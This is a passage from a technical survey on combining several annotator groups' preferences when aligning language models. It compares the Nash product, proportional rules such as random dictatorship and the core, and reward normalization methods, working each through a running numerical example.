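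Let $J$ be the true Nash product, raised to the power $1/K$ for $K$ equally weighted types, with $n$ comparisons from each. Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\left(L^2+\frac{DL^2\log D}{K}+\log\frac K\delta\right)}.$$

The bound halves when every type provides four times as many comparisons. The number of features affects the bound less when there are more types, because the comparisons from all types are used to estimate the same directions. The coefficient $C^*$ is larger when the comparisons provide little information about the responses that the best policy gives. Estimating the directions jointly improves on learning each type separately only when $L^2$ is much smaller than both $K$ and $D$. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee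 an error that falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

The average and the minimum have the same bound as the Nash product, so these results give no statistical reason to prefer it. In the simulation, the method got closer to the best Nash score than fitting each type separately did, while pooled reward models stayed far from it even with more data. The method's policies also scored higher than a pooled model's on both the average and the minimum. This is evidence for keeping the types separate, but finding the best rule would require applying different rules to the same learned rewards.

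### The constant that keeps values positive

The product makes sense only if every value is positive, so Zhong and colleagues add to every reward the constant $C_0$, which must exceed the largest possible absolute value of $\theta_k^\top\phi$. The constant cancels from every comparison, so it can't be estimated from comparison data. They acknowledge that different choices of $C_0$ may lead to different policies, and their guarantees apply only once it is fixed.

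Adding $C_0$ to every reward has the same effect as lowering every type's starting level by $C_0$. In the running example, this can take the policy all the way to either type's favorite.

| Constant added to every reward | Best policy, equal weights | Best policy, 70/30 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% B, 17% C | 90% B, 10% A |
| 1 | 75% B, 25% C | 85% B, 15% A |
| 4 | 50% B, 50% C | 70% B, 30% A |
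| 10 | C | 40% B, 60% A |
| 18 | C | A |

For large $C_0$, $\log(C_0+V_k)$ is close to $\log C_0+V_k/C_0$, so maximizing the product is almost the same as maximizing the weighted average, which favors C with equal weights and A with 70/30 weights. The product also loses scale invariance, because doubling $\theta_k$ without doubling $C_0$ no longer multiplies type $k$'s value by a constant.

The guarantees cover only policies that always give the same response to a prompt, but $C_0$ also affects which of these policies the rule chooses. With equal weights, the product for B is $(2+C_0)^2$ and the product for C is $C_0(5+C_0)$, so C wins once $C_0$ is greater than 4. If the example's rewards were the values of $\theta_k^\top\phi$, the positivity condition would require $C_0$ to be greater than 5. The rule would then always choose C over the compromise B, even though C is worth no more to the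 majority than its worst response.

The origin of the feature space is a similar choice. Adding the same vector $v$ to the features of every response leaves all comparisons unchanged but adds $\theta_k^\top v$ to type $k$'s rewards, a different constant for each type. If a developer uses a pretrained model's features, the disagreement point therefore depends partly on the origin of that model's feature space. Subtracting the value of a named policy from each $V_k$ removes both problems, because $C_0$ and $\theta_k^\top v$ then cancel.

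### Do people prefer the product?

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people agree with the choices the axioms lead to. US adults were asked to advise a local health department. Each scenario had three equally large groups and three proposals, and participants chose the best compromise. The proposals shortened waits or travel, lowered costs, or lengthened lives by amounts of 1, 51 or 101.

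In one scenario, one proposal saves each of three groups \$51 per visit, while another saves one group \$1 and the other two \$101 each. The second proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the first has the higher product (about 133,000 against 10,000). Participants saw the numbers either alone or with charts, and each condition had 102 people. One chart showed the sum as an area, and another showed the product as a volume.

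| | Numbers only | With one or both charts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the product's proposal when the rules disagreed | 54% | 67–76% |
| Chose the sum's proposal when the rules disagreed | 17% | 11–18% |
| Chose the shared favorite when the rules agreed | 42% | 64–76% |

The product won clearly in every condition, including the one with only the area chart. The numbers-only result is harder to interpret, because only 42% of the choices in that condition were for the proposal that both rules favored, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Participants also preferred the product's choices to those of the minimum and to those of a sum with an inequality penalty of any size.

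The study has two limits when applied to reward models. Every group's outcomes were in the same units, so the study didn't test whether people would accept a rule that ignores scale. The outcomes also had a natural zero, which was no improvement. If we add 50 to every outcome in the scenario above, the unequal proposal has the higher product. The participants therefore supported the product only as measured from a meaningful starting point, which a developer has to supply.

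The choice of rule may also matter less often than these scenarios suggest. The sum and the product disagreed on only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios with outcomes of 1, 51 and 101. They disagreed on 17% of scenarios with outcomes drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101, but on under 1% of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a large survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars.

### Does ignoring scale ignore strong feelings?

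Multiplying a type's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy maximizes the Nash product, so the rule treats a type that cares a lot the same as one that cares a little. In the earlier example, 90% of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive, with reward differences of 0.5 and 10.5. Maximizing the average reward selects the inoffensive response. Under the Nash product, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and each type's worst response as its starting level, the policy gives the offensive response 90% of the time. It would do the same if the minority's difference were 0.5 or 1,000. When there are only two responses and the two types prefer different ones, the probability of each response equals the weight of the type that prefers it.

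Ignoring the fitted difference of 10.5 is a serious drawback if the difference reflects how much the minority minds, but an advantage if it reflects only careful annotators or weak regularization. Nash's theory can't be used to decide between these views, because it concerns what self-interested people would agree to, and someone who cares deeply about an outcome may have no bargaining power.

Still, the rule does use differences in strength within a type. Suppose the offensive response comes up on only one of ten equally common prompts. On the other nine, the majority has the same slight preference as before and the minority is indifferent. The Nash policy now gives the majority's preferred response on those nine prompts and never gives the offensive response on the tenth. The minority has a tenth of the weight, and all of it goes to the one prompt it cares about. In the running example,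 if B were worth 4 to the minority instead of 2, with C still worth 5, the equal-weight policy would always give B. In both cases, the rule compares a type's rewards only with other rewards of the same type.

The rule therefore still depends on getting those comparisons right. Gupta and colleagues point out that Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can change when a transformation stretches some parts of a utility scale more than others, and they name RLHF as one source of such distortions. In their example, the first agent wants to be at 0 and the second at 1, and each agent's cost is its squared distance from that point. The Nash solution is the midpoint. Squaring the first agent's costs again leaves its ranking of positions unchanged but moves the solution to about 0.60, farther from 0.

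Nearly unanimous comparisons could distort rewards in this way. The minority in the running example chooses C over B 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 3. Suppose the data contain too few dissenting answers and the reward model fits a difference of 6, making C seem worth 8 to the minority. The equal-weight Nash policy then drops B and gives A and C half the time each. On the true rewards, the majority gets 1.5 and the minority 2.5. The original policy of 5/6 B and 1/6 C also gives the minority 2.5 but gives the majority 1.67, so the error leads to a Pareto-dominated policy.

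## Proportional rules: give each group influence in line with its share

In the example of the offensive response, the weighted Nash product gives each response a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it. Proportional rules require this kind of outcome. Depending on the rule, a type's share entitles it to a share of the responses, of the power to veto policies, or of the value it could get if it controlled the policy alone.

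### Shares of probability

The simplest proportional rule is *random dictatorship*. For each answer, the developer picks an annotator at random and gives that annotator's favorite response. In the running example, the policy gives A 70% of the time and C 30%, so the majority's value is 2.1 and the minority's is 1.5. To do this with one model, a developer could train a policy for each type, sample responses from these policies in proportion to the types' shares, and fit a single policy to the samples.

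Random dictatorship uses only the types' shares and favorite responses, so it needs neither a common scale nor a zero point. It is also *strategyproof*, meaning that annotators can't gain by misstating their preferences, because an annotator's answer matters only when that annotator is drawn. Small changes in opinion also have small effects. Suppose 50.1% of annotators prefer one of two responses. Maximizing a pooled reward without a KL penalty always gives that response, and if 0.2% of annotators switch sides, it always gives the other. Under random dictatorship, the probabilities change by 0.2 percentage points.

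Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, turn the last two advantages into axioms. Let $w(y)$ be the share of annotators whose favorite response is $y$. *Population-proportional alignment* requires

$$\pi(y)\ge\alpha\,w(y)$$

for every response, where $\alpha$ is positive and may depend on the population. At $\alpha=1$, the policy matches the shares exactly. *Population-bounded manipulability* limits what the annotators who favor $y$ can achieve by misreporting their preferences. Whatever they report, the probability of $y$ must stay below $\gamma\,w(y)+1-\gamma$ for some fixed positive $\gamma$, so only a group that makes up the whole population can get its favorite every time.

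Random dictatorship meets both axioms with $\alpha=\gamma=1$, while choosing the response with the highest Borda score meets neither. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, 45% rank them Y, X, Z, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. X has the highest Borda score. But if the second group pretends to rank X last, Y has the highest score, and 45% of the annotators always get their favorite.

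### Inferring the shares from anonymous comparisons

A developer who knows the annotators' types can use random dictatorship directly. Kim and colleagues want a method that also works with anonymous comparisons. They use two populations to prove that such comparisons don't determine each type's share.

| Ranking, best to worst | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 1/3 | 2/3 |
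| Y, X, Z | 1/3 | 0 |
| Z, X, Y | 1/3 | 0 |
| Z, Y, X | 0 | 1/3 |

In both populations, X beats Y, X beats Z and Y beats Z, each in two thirds of comparisons. Yet random dictatorship picks each response a third of the time in the first population and never picks Y in the second.

The comparisons do set upper limits on the shares. Anyone whose favorite is X chooses it in every comparison, so the share of such people can't exceed $u(X)$, X's lowest win rate against any other response. This limit is 2/3 for X and 1/3 each for Y and Z. The method gives each response a probability proportional to its limit, which is 1/2 for X and 1/4 each for Y and Z. Each group then gets at least $1/\sum_y u(y)$ of its share, here three quarters, whichever population is the real one.

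The guarantee can be much weaker. If ten responses all tie with each other, half the annotators might share a favorite that the other half rank last. A cautious policy gives each response 10% of the time, only a fifth of the first group's 50% share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share in all populations with $M$ responses.

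The limits also assume that annotators answer according to fixed rankings. If they did in the running example, the limits for A, B and C would be 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and the policy would give them 54%, 23% and 23% of the time. With Bradley-Terry choice noise, A beats B in only 55% of comparisons, so A's limit would fall to 0.55, although 70% of annotators favor it. The policy would then give A 41% of the time, B 34% and C 25%. A would get only 59% of the majority's 70% share, less than the 75% guaranteed by the formula.

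Both axioms depend only on each group's favorite. In the noise-free version, the minority could raise the probability of C from 23% to 30% by pretending to like B least. But the minority's value would fall from 1.62 to 1.5, because it likes B more than A.

### A dial between shares and majorities

Some developers may want the policy to favor a *Condorcet winner*, a response that beats every other in a majority of comparisons. No rule can always choose such a response and also satisfy population-proportional alignment. If 51% of annotators prefer one of two responses, always choosing the Condorcet winner gives the other response zero probability, but population-proportional alignment requires it to have some.

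Kim and colleagues therefore add a dial $\kappa\ge0$, with

$$\pi(y)\propto u(y)\,e^{\kappa u(y)}.$$

Setting $\kappa=0$ gives the original method. As $\kappa$ grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest limit, which is the Condorcet winner if one exists. In the noise-free running example, $\kappa=5$ raises the probability of A from 54% to 90%.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies and on the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One language-model test asked for a favorite color, with 1,000 simulated annotators and ten possible answers. The other two used 52,000 general prompts and two simulated groups, split 80 to 20, that disagreed about how expert or how friendly a response should be. The table compares $\kappa=0$ with standard training, which was pooled reward training for movies and DPO for the language model. The win rate is how often annotators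 prefer the policy's response to a baseline's. The baseline was a uniform policy for movies and the original model for the language-model tests. The second number in each cell is $\alpha$, the fraction of its share that the worst-represented group gets.

| Test | Proportional method | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Movies | 59.9%, 0.49 | 77.8%, 0 |
| Colors | 61.6%, 0.09 | 85.7%, 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1%, 0.14 | 77.0%, 0.13 |
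| Friendliness | 84.0%, 0.50 | 84.8%, 0.38 |

The lower win rates are not surprising, since a policy can raise its win rate by always giving the most popular response. The values of $\alpha$ are more concerning, because the theory guarantees exact proportionality when there are only two kinds of response, but the trained models reached 0.14 and 0.50. Part of the gap may be measurement error, because GPT-4.1 judged which group each response suited. The movie test gives better support for the second axiom. Misreporting raised the probability of a group's favorite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under pooled reward training, but by 0.09 points under the new method at $\kappa=1$.

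### Shares of veto power

A type can also influence the outcome by blocking policies. The economist Hervé Moulin proposed the *proportional veto core* in 1981, on the principle that x% of people should be able to block x% of the options. Alamdari and colleagues apply it to policies, using volume to measure what fraction of all possible policies a set contains. A coalition with a share $s$ of the annotators can block a policy if its members all prefer every policy in some set that makes up more than $1-s$ of the total volume. For example, 60% of annotators can block a policy if they agree that more than 40% of all policies are better. The proportional veto core contains every policy that no coalition can block.

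To find one, Alamdari and colleagues let $n$ annotators take turns cutting away parts of the policy space:

1. The first annotator removes the policies that give them the least value, up to slightly less than $1/n$ of the original volume. This amounts to setting a minimum value for that annotator, which a binary search can find.
2. Each of the others does the same with the policies that remain.
3. The developer picks the remaining policy with the highest total value, so that no other policy Pareto-dominates it.

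Because the cuts add up to slightly less than the whole space, something always remains.

In the running example, each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are A, B and C. If the majority's annotators go first, they remove the 70% of the area where policies are worth less than 2.05 to them. The minority then removes almost everything else, leaving a policy close to its favorite of those that remained, which is 95% B and 5% A. If the minority goes first, it removes every policy worth less than 1.73 to it, and the result is close to 87% B and 13% A. The proportional veto core consists of the mixtures between these two. It excludes random dictatorship, which gives the minority only 1.5.

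Shifting or rescaling a type's rewards doesn't change which policies it prefers, so it doesn't change the veto core. But the core depends on the list of responses. If the developer adds the gibberish response from the earlier example, most policies produce it often, and the types use up their vetoes on those policies. The minority can then no longer block the policy that always gives A, and the majority can block only policies worth less than 0.30 to it. Most of the strings a language model could produce are gibberish, so a developer would first have to restrict the list to plausible responses. Computation is also an obstacle, and Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of agents, states and actions.

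### Fair shares of value

Suppose each type controlled a share of the probability equal to its share of the population. It could spend this on its favorite response, and the rest of the policy would at worst always give its least favorite. If $d_k$ is the value of type $k$'s worst response and $V_k^{\max}$ that of its best, the type is sure of

$$d_k+w_k\,(V_k^{\max}-d_k).$$

This is its *fair share*. In the running example, the fair shares are $0.7\times3=2.1$ for the majority and $0.3\times5=1.5$ for the minority.

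Random dictatorship gives both types exactly their fair shares, but the types can do better by cooperating. The Nash product with 70/30 weights chooses B 90% of the time and A 10%, for values of 2.1 and 1.8. This policy Pareto-dominates random dictatorship, so it also respects both fair shares. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) describes the same problem in city budgets that residents vote on. If every voter controls an equal part of the money, two camps may fund their separate favorites even though everyone would be better off with a project both camps like.

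Types can also combine their shares. A policy is in the *core* if no coalition could do better with the probability its members jointly control. With a total share $w_S$, a coalition objects to $\pi$ if there is a lottery $z$ such that

$$w_S\,\big(V_k(z)-d_k\big)\ge V_k(\pi)-d_k$$

for every type $k$ in the coalition, with a strict inequality for at least one. For a single type, this means that it gets less than its fair share. For all types together, it means that another policy Pareto-dominates $\pi$.

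Coalitions in between make the core more demanding, as an example from *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) shows. Four equally common types each value a response at 1 if they like it and 0 if they don't. The first type likes only X, the second likes X and Y, the third likes only Y, and the fourth likes only Z. A policy with 35% X, 35% Y and 30% Z gives the types 0.35, 0.70, 0.35 and 0.30, all above the fair share of 0.25. But the first three types control 75% of the probability, and if they split it evenly between X and Y, they get 0.375, 0.75 and 0.375 without the fourth type's help. Maximizing the equal-weight Nash product produces the same split and gives Z the remaining 25%.

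### Why the Nash product is in the core

Without a KL penalty, maximizing the weighted Nash product always gives a lottery in the core if each type's gains are measured from its worst response. Aziz and colleagues prove this for preferences that only divide options into liked and disliked, and Fain and colleagues prove it for any utilities that are linear in the allocation. The second result applies here because type values are linear in the probabilities of a lottery.

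The proof uses the training weights. Let $g_k(\pi)=V_k(\pi)-d_k$ be type $k$'s gain and $\pi^*$ the Nash policy. This policy also maximizes the weighted sum of gains with weights $w_k/g_k(\pi^*)$, and at $\pi^*$ the sum is $\sum_k w_k=1$. For every lottery $z$, therefore,

$$\sum_k w_k\,\frac{g_k(z)}{g_k(\pi^*)}\le1.$$

If a coalition could object with $z$, the ratio $g_k(z)/g_k(\pi^*)$ would be at least $1/w_S$ for all its members and higher for at least one. Their terms alone would then add up to more than 1. The other terms can't be negative, because no lottery is worse for a type than its worst response. The full sum would therefore also exceed 1, which is impossible, so no coalition can object.

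Fain and colleagues also describe the result in terms of a *Lindahl equilibrium*, in which people face different prices for the same public good and, given their budgets, all choose the same amount of it. In the running example, let each type's budget be its population share. Giving all the time to B costs the majority 2/3 and the minority 1/3, while giving all the time to A costs the majority 1 and the minority nothing. To get 90% B and 10% A, the majority spends 0.6 on B and 0.1 on A, and the minority spends its whole 0.3 on B. The types can afford this much B because they split its cost, whereas under random dictatorship each type pays for its own favorite alone.

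The core can contain many policies. In the running example, it contains every mixture of A and B with between 75% and 90% B. Maximizing the Nash product gives the end of this range that is best for the minority, and the majority gets only its fair share. A mixture with 80% B, with values of 2.2 and 1.6, would let both types benefit from cooperating.

The guarantee also depends on the starting levels. If they come from a reference policy, some terms in the sum can be negative, and the proof fails. With equal weights and a reference policy that picks C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, the Nash policy gives the majority 1.29, which is below its fair share of 1.5. Starting from the worst response avoids this problem but makes the fair shares depend on which responses are listed. Adding the gibberish response lowers the fair shares to −0.9 and −5.5, so every policy that mixes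 only A and B, or only B and C, meets both shares.

A KL penalty weakens the guarantee too. If the developer maximizes the logarithm of the Nash product minus the penalty, the same argument gives

$$g_k(\pi^*)\ge\frac{w_k\,g_k(z)}{1+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(z\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

for every lottery $z$. With $\beta=0.1$ and equal reference probabilities for three responses, each type is sure of at least 90% of its fair gain. But if the reference policy gives a type's favorite response only once in a million times, choosing that response as $z$ guarantees just 42%.

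Protecting every coalition doesn't always lower total utility much. In seven real budget votes, Fain and colleagues found that a core allocation, rounded to whole projects, almost always funded the same projects as maximizing total utility. They suggest this may be because voters' preferences were roughly independent, and expect larger differences when a sizable minority wants different things from the majority. In simulations by Aziz and colleagues with 3 to 20 people and random likes and dislikes, maximizing the Nash product achieved 88% to 98% of the highest possible total utility on average.

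### Efficiency or honest answers

Random dictatorship is strategyproof but can be inefficient, while the Nash product is efficient but can be manipulated by annotators. Aziz and colleagues explain that this trade-off is unavoidable, citing a 2005 proof that no rule can be efficient and strategyproof while guaranteeing everyone a fair share, even when people simply like or dislike each option.

Manipulating the Nash product is a form of free riding. In the running example, suppose the majority's annotators understate how much they like B, so that its fitted reward is 1.9 instead of 2. The Nash policy then moves from 90% B to 82% B and 18% A, because the majority seems to benefit less from B. The majority's true value rises from 2.1 to 2.18, and the minority's falls from 1.8 to 1.64. But nothing the majority reports can push the minority below its fair share of 1.5, which depends only on the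 minority's own rewards and population share.

Annotators who want to manipulate the policy also need to know a lot about everyone else's preferences. Fain and colleagues note that if people know only the distribution that others' preferences come from, the expected gain from lying disappears as the population grows. This result is less reassuring for annotator types, because a large group that coordinates its answers can still affect the outcome.

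Aziz and colleagues discuss a strategyproof alternative called the *conditional utilitarian* rule. Each annotator's share of the probability goes to whichever of the responses they like is most popular with everyone else. If everyone in the running example likes all but their worst response, the policy always gives B. The majority then gets 2, slightly less than its fair share of 2.1, because likes don't show that it prefers A to B. The rule can also be very inefficient in the worst case when there are many annotators.

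### The objection to random answers

One objection to proportional rules is that a model that answers at random may give opposite answers to someone who asks the same question twice, and sometimes gives a response that most people reject. In the running example, the policy under random dictatorship gives C 30% of the time, although 70% of annotators like it least.

The objection is strongest when a question has a correct answer. If 30% of annotators believe something false, that is no reason for the model to assert it 30% of the time. Where people disagree about tastes or values, it matters how often the decision comes up. Aziz and colleagues think mixtures suit frequent decisions with low stakes, such as how to divide a public television channel's airtime. For rare decisions with high stakes, they consider a single outcome ideal and randomization second best.

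Some applications need varied outputs. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) is about matching a model's outputs to the distribution of human values, which would be useful for simulating a survey. It also names two alternatives that may suit other settings. In *Overton* alignment, a single response covers the range of reasonable views, and in *steerable* alignment, the model adapts to a chosen perspective. Like B, an Overton response can be acceptable to every type without being anyone's favorite. In that case random dictatorship would never choose it, but the Nash product might choose it most of the time.

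The objection is therefore weaker against the Nash product than against random dictatorship. In the running example, random dictatorship gives the majority its worst response 30% of the time and the minority its worst 70% of the time. Under the weighted Nash product, these figures are 0% and 10%.

When there is no compromise response, a policy may have to randomize to respect fair shares. In the example of the response that 10% of people find offensive, any policy that respects both fair shares must give that response exactly 90% of the time. Such a policy achieves only about half of the highest possible average gain over each type's worst response. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all the attainable welfare, whatever the weights. On their four datasets, the loss was smaller where the average majority was larger.

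A developer can avoid some of this randomness by choosing one response per prompt and balancing the types across prompts. The model is then consistent, but the prompts may not divide evenly according to the types' shares. If the types disagree on only five equally important prompts, a type with 10% of the population is entitled to decide half a prompt. Committee elections raise the same problem, because a candidate is either elected or not. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) uses the Nash product to prove that a committee in the core always exists when there are at most eight voters.

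Another option is to keep the lottery but limit how often it gives certain responses. In *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026), a developer sends each request to one of several model versions at random, and each stakeholder accepts or rejects the whole mixture. A regulator might cap harmful replies at 0.3%. Such caps work for people who care about how often a bad response occurs, but not for those who think the model should never give it. A single demanding stakeholder can also reject every mixture, even though the developer still has to deploy something.

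## Can the types' rewards be put on a common scale?

Of the four rules, the average and the minimum need the types' rewards to be on a common scale, while the Nash product and most proportional rules do not. This scale can't be inferred from comparisons, because they measure each type's reward in units of that type's own choice noise. A developer who wants to add the rewards therefore has to adopt a *normalization*, a convention that fixes the shift and scale of each type's reward.

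In the running example, suppose one unit of the minority's reward counts as much as $s$ units of the majority's. The weights in this section are equal unless stated otherwise, so that group size does not affect the scores. A, B and C then score 3, $2+2s$ and $5s$, so A wins if $s$ is below 1/2, B wins if it is between 1/2 and 2/3, and C wins if it is above 2/3. Using the raw rewards means setting $s=1$, which gives scores of 3, 4 and 5 and selects C.

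| Normalization | Type $k$'s value becomes | What it treats as equal for every type |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the reference policy | $V_k(\pi)-V_k(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | The starting point |
| Unit range | $\dfrac{V_k(\pi)-V_k^{\min}}{V_k^{\max}-V_k^{\min}}$ | The step from the worst policy to the best |
| Unit variance | $\dfrac{V_k(\pi)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$ | The spread of rewards over a list of responses |
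| Unit parameter norm | $\dfrac{V_k(\pi)}{\lVert\theta_k\rVert}$ | The length of the coefficient vector |
| Quantile | $F_k(V_k(\pi))$ | The fraction of policies that are no better |

Here $V_k^{\min}$ and $V_k^{\max}$ are the type's lowest and highest possible values, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of its rewards over some list of responses, $\theta_k$ is the coefficient vector of a linear reward model, and $F_k(v)$ is the fraction of all policies worth at most $v$ to the type.

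### Subtracting the reference policy's value

Subtraction fixes the zero point but doesn't change the scale. It can't change which policy has the highest weighted sum, so that is still C in the example. It can change the max-min choice, where using it amounts to assuming that the reference policy serves every type equally well. That assumption is false if the reference model already favors one type.

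The zero also matters when a developer bends the rewards before adding them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) recommends a transformation with diminishing returns, the logarithm of the sigmoid. Any such curve gives different results for different zero points, so the method first picks a reference response $y_0$ for each prompt and uses

$$\log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,y_0)\big).$$

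Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the log of the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y_0$. Summing it over the two types gives the following scores in the running example.

| Reference response | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.39 | −1.44 | −3.06 |
| B | −2.44 | −1.39 | −2.18 |
| C | −5.06 | −3.18 | −1.39 |

The transformation favors whichever response serves as the reference, because it caps a type's gain over the reference at $\log 2$, about 0.69, but doesn't limit its loss. Any response that hurts one type relative to the reference therefore tends to score poorly. When types conflict, the choice of reference alone can determine which response scores highest.

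### Unit range

*Relative utilitarianism* rescales each type's values to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. In the example, the majority's rewards become 1, 0.67 and 0, and the minority's become 0, 0.4 and 1. The sums are 1, 1.07 and 1, so B wins. The exchange rate is $s=3/5$.

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that this rule is the only one that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms for preferences over lotteries. The axiom they weaken most requires a rule to rank two options using only people's views of those two. As in Sen's result, a rule restricted in this way can't take account of how strong a preference is, because its strength shows only in comparisons with other options.

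Scaling each type's rewards to run from 0 to 1 assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst outcomes. Moving one percentage point of probability from a type's worst response to its best then counts the same for every type. As a claim about welfare, this assumption is often false. For example, someone who barely cares how a chatbot formats its lists gets the same range as someone whose medical treatment depends on the answer.

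Unit range also removes the utilitarian rule's protection for minorities with more at stake. In the earlier example of the offensive response, it turns the reward differences of 0.5 and 10.5 into 1 each, so that response wins by 0.9 to 0.1 with population weights. Defenders can drop the claim about welfare and argue that equal ranges share influence fairly, much as each voter gets one vote. That position is respectable, but the sum no longer measures who gains most, which was the utilitarian's reason for adding rewards.

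Scaling by range is also fragile in practice, because a range depends on a type's two most extreme rewards, which reward models estimate least reliably. When a preference is nearly unanimous, the fitted difference in reward can be almost any size. If the model overrates one response enough to double a type's range, scaling halves that type's influence on comparisons between all the other responses.

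### Unit variance

Dividing by the standard deviation uses all of a type's rewards instead of only the two extremes. Over A, B and C, the standard deviation is 1.25 for the majority and 2.05 for the minority, so $s$ is 0.61. Without the constants, the sums are 2.41, 2.58 and 2.43, so B again has the highest.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend this method in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They treat combining people's utilities and combining rival moral theories as the same formal problem. They reject the other statistical methods in the literature and argue that equal variance is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say.

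Unit variance and unit range give different results when a type cares about something rare. Suppose one type objects to a single response in a hundred and is indifferent among the rest, while another type likes half of the responses and dislikes the other half. Under unit range, the difference between the highest and lowest reward is 1 for both types. Under unit variance, it is about 10 for the first type and 2 for the second. We could say that each type has the same total influence, but the first type's is concentrated on one response. This makes sense if the objection is serious, and much less sense if the type has one mild complaint and no other opinions.

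*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a researcher who worked with the three philosophers on the problem, says that the search for a principled normalization in a sense failed, because no candidate was clearly best. A companion post, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, lists further options, including one that sets each person's mean to 0 and maximum to 1. That option gives equal weight to what each type would gain by getting its favorite response instead of a random one. In the running example, the gain is 1.33 for the majority and 2.67 for the minority, so $s$ is exactly 1/2 and A ties with B. The comparison data don't favor this convention over the other two, or either of those over this one.

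### Unit parameter norm

If every type's reward is linear in the same features, a developer can instead rescale each coefficient vector $\theta_k$ to length 1. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) use a similar normalization in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked 26 people to make about 40 comparisons each between possible outcomes of a heart allocation system. The outcomes differed on six objectives, such as life years gained per donor and survival on the waiting list. From each person's answers they estimated six weights, which they scaled to sum to 1 and then averaged across people. The average weight was 0.37 for life years, 0.28 for waitlist survival and 0.04 for the distance a heart travels.

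Zilberstein and colleagues also use a second convention, in which the squares of the weights sum to 1. They correctly treat the two conventions as equivalent descriptions of one person's preferences, but the choice between them matters when we average over people. It changes how much influence people with broad concerns have relative to people with narrow ones. Someone who spreads their weight evenly over all six objectives counts 2.4 times as much under the second convention as under the first, relative to someone who cares about only one.

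The units of the features matter too. Suppose the running example has two features, with the majority caring only about the first and the minority only about the second. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, unit norm gives the same scores as unit range, and B wins. If the developer records the second feature on a scale from 0 to 2, the minority's coefficient halves, rescaling to unit norm doubles it back, and C wins with a score of 2 against 1.47 for B. Zilberstein and colleagues deal with this by putting all six objectives on a scale from 0 to 1. Experts can at least inspect that choice for a transplant system, but the features inside a language model have no such natural units.

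In simulations on historical data, the trained policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US system. This is good evidence that a policy can be optimized for the averaged weights, but the simulations didn't test whether averaging was the right way to combine the 26 people's weights.

### The list of responses sets the scale

Range and variance both depend on which responses the developer includes. For example, adding the earlier gibberish response, worth −10 to both types, can change them.

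| Normalization | $s$ without gibberish | Choice | $s$ with gibberish | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 1 | C | 1 | C |
| Unit range | 0.60 | B | 0.87 | C |
| Unit variance | 0.61 | B | 0.92 | C |
| Mean 0, maximum 1 | 0.50 | A or B | 0.74 | C |

No policy under consideration would ever give the gibberish, but including it on the list changes the choice from the compromise to the minority's favorite. Adding a dull response worth −2 to both types instead of the gibberish also makes C win under unit range and unit variance, though B wins if each type's mean is set to 0 and its maximum to 1. Under unit variance, the result depends on how often a response appears on the list, and C wins once gibberish makes up about 0.5% of it.

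Changing how often A, B and C appear has no such effect. A variance is a weighted sum of squared differences over all pairs of responses, and the weights are the same for both types. The majority's reward differences are between 1/2 and 2/3 the size of the minority's on every pair, so $s$ also stays between 1/2 and 2/3, where B wins. The problem comes from responses for which this ratio is different. Gibberish, for example, is about equally bad for both types, so the larger its share of the list, the closer $s$ gets to 1.

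*Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every normalization either makes one party a dictator, allows Pareto-dominated outcomes, or depends on irrelevant alternatives. Dhillon and Mertens would add that these alternatives are relevant, since they carry information about how strong each type's preferences are. But that defense requires a justified choice of alternatives, such as all the outcomes that could realistically happen. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is probably a large sample of responses from the reference policy, fixed in advance and the same for every type.

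### Quantiles instead of rewards

A more radical option is to discard reward sizes and record only where a policy stands in each type's ranking of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues call a policy *q-quantile fair* if every type finds it at least as good as a fraction $q$ of all policies, measured by volume as in the proportional veto core. Their *max-quantile* rule selects the policy with the highest $q$. Like the veto core, it requires neither a zero point nor a scale for rewards.

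In the running example, always giving B is at least as good as 67% of policies for the majority but only 40% for the minority. The max-quantile policy gives B 89% of the time and C 11% of the time, which makes it at least as good as 53% of policies for both types. Its value is 1.78 for the majority and 2.33 for the minority.

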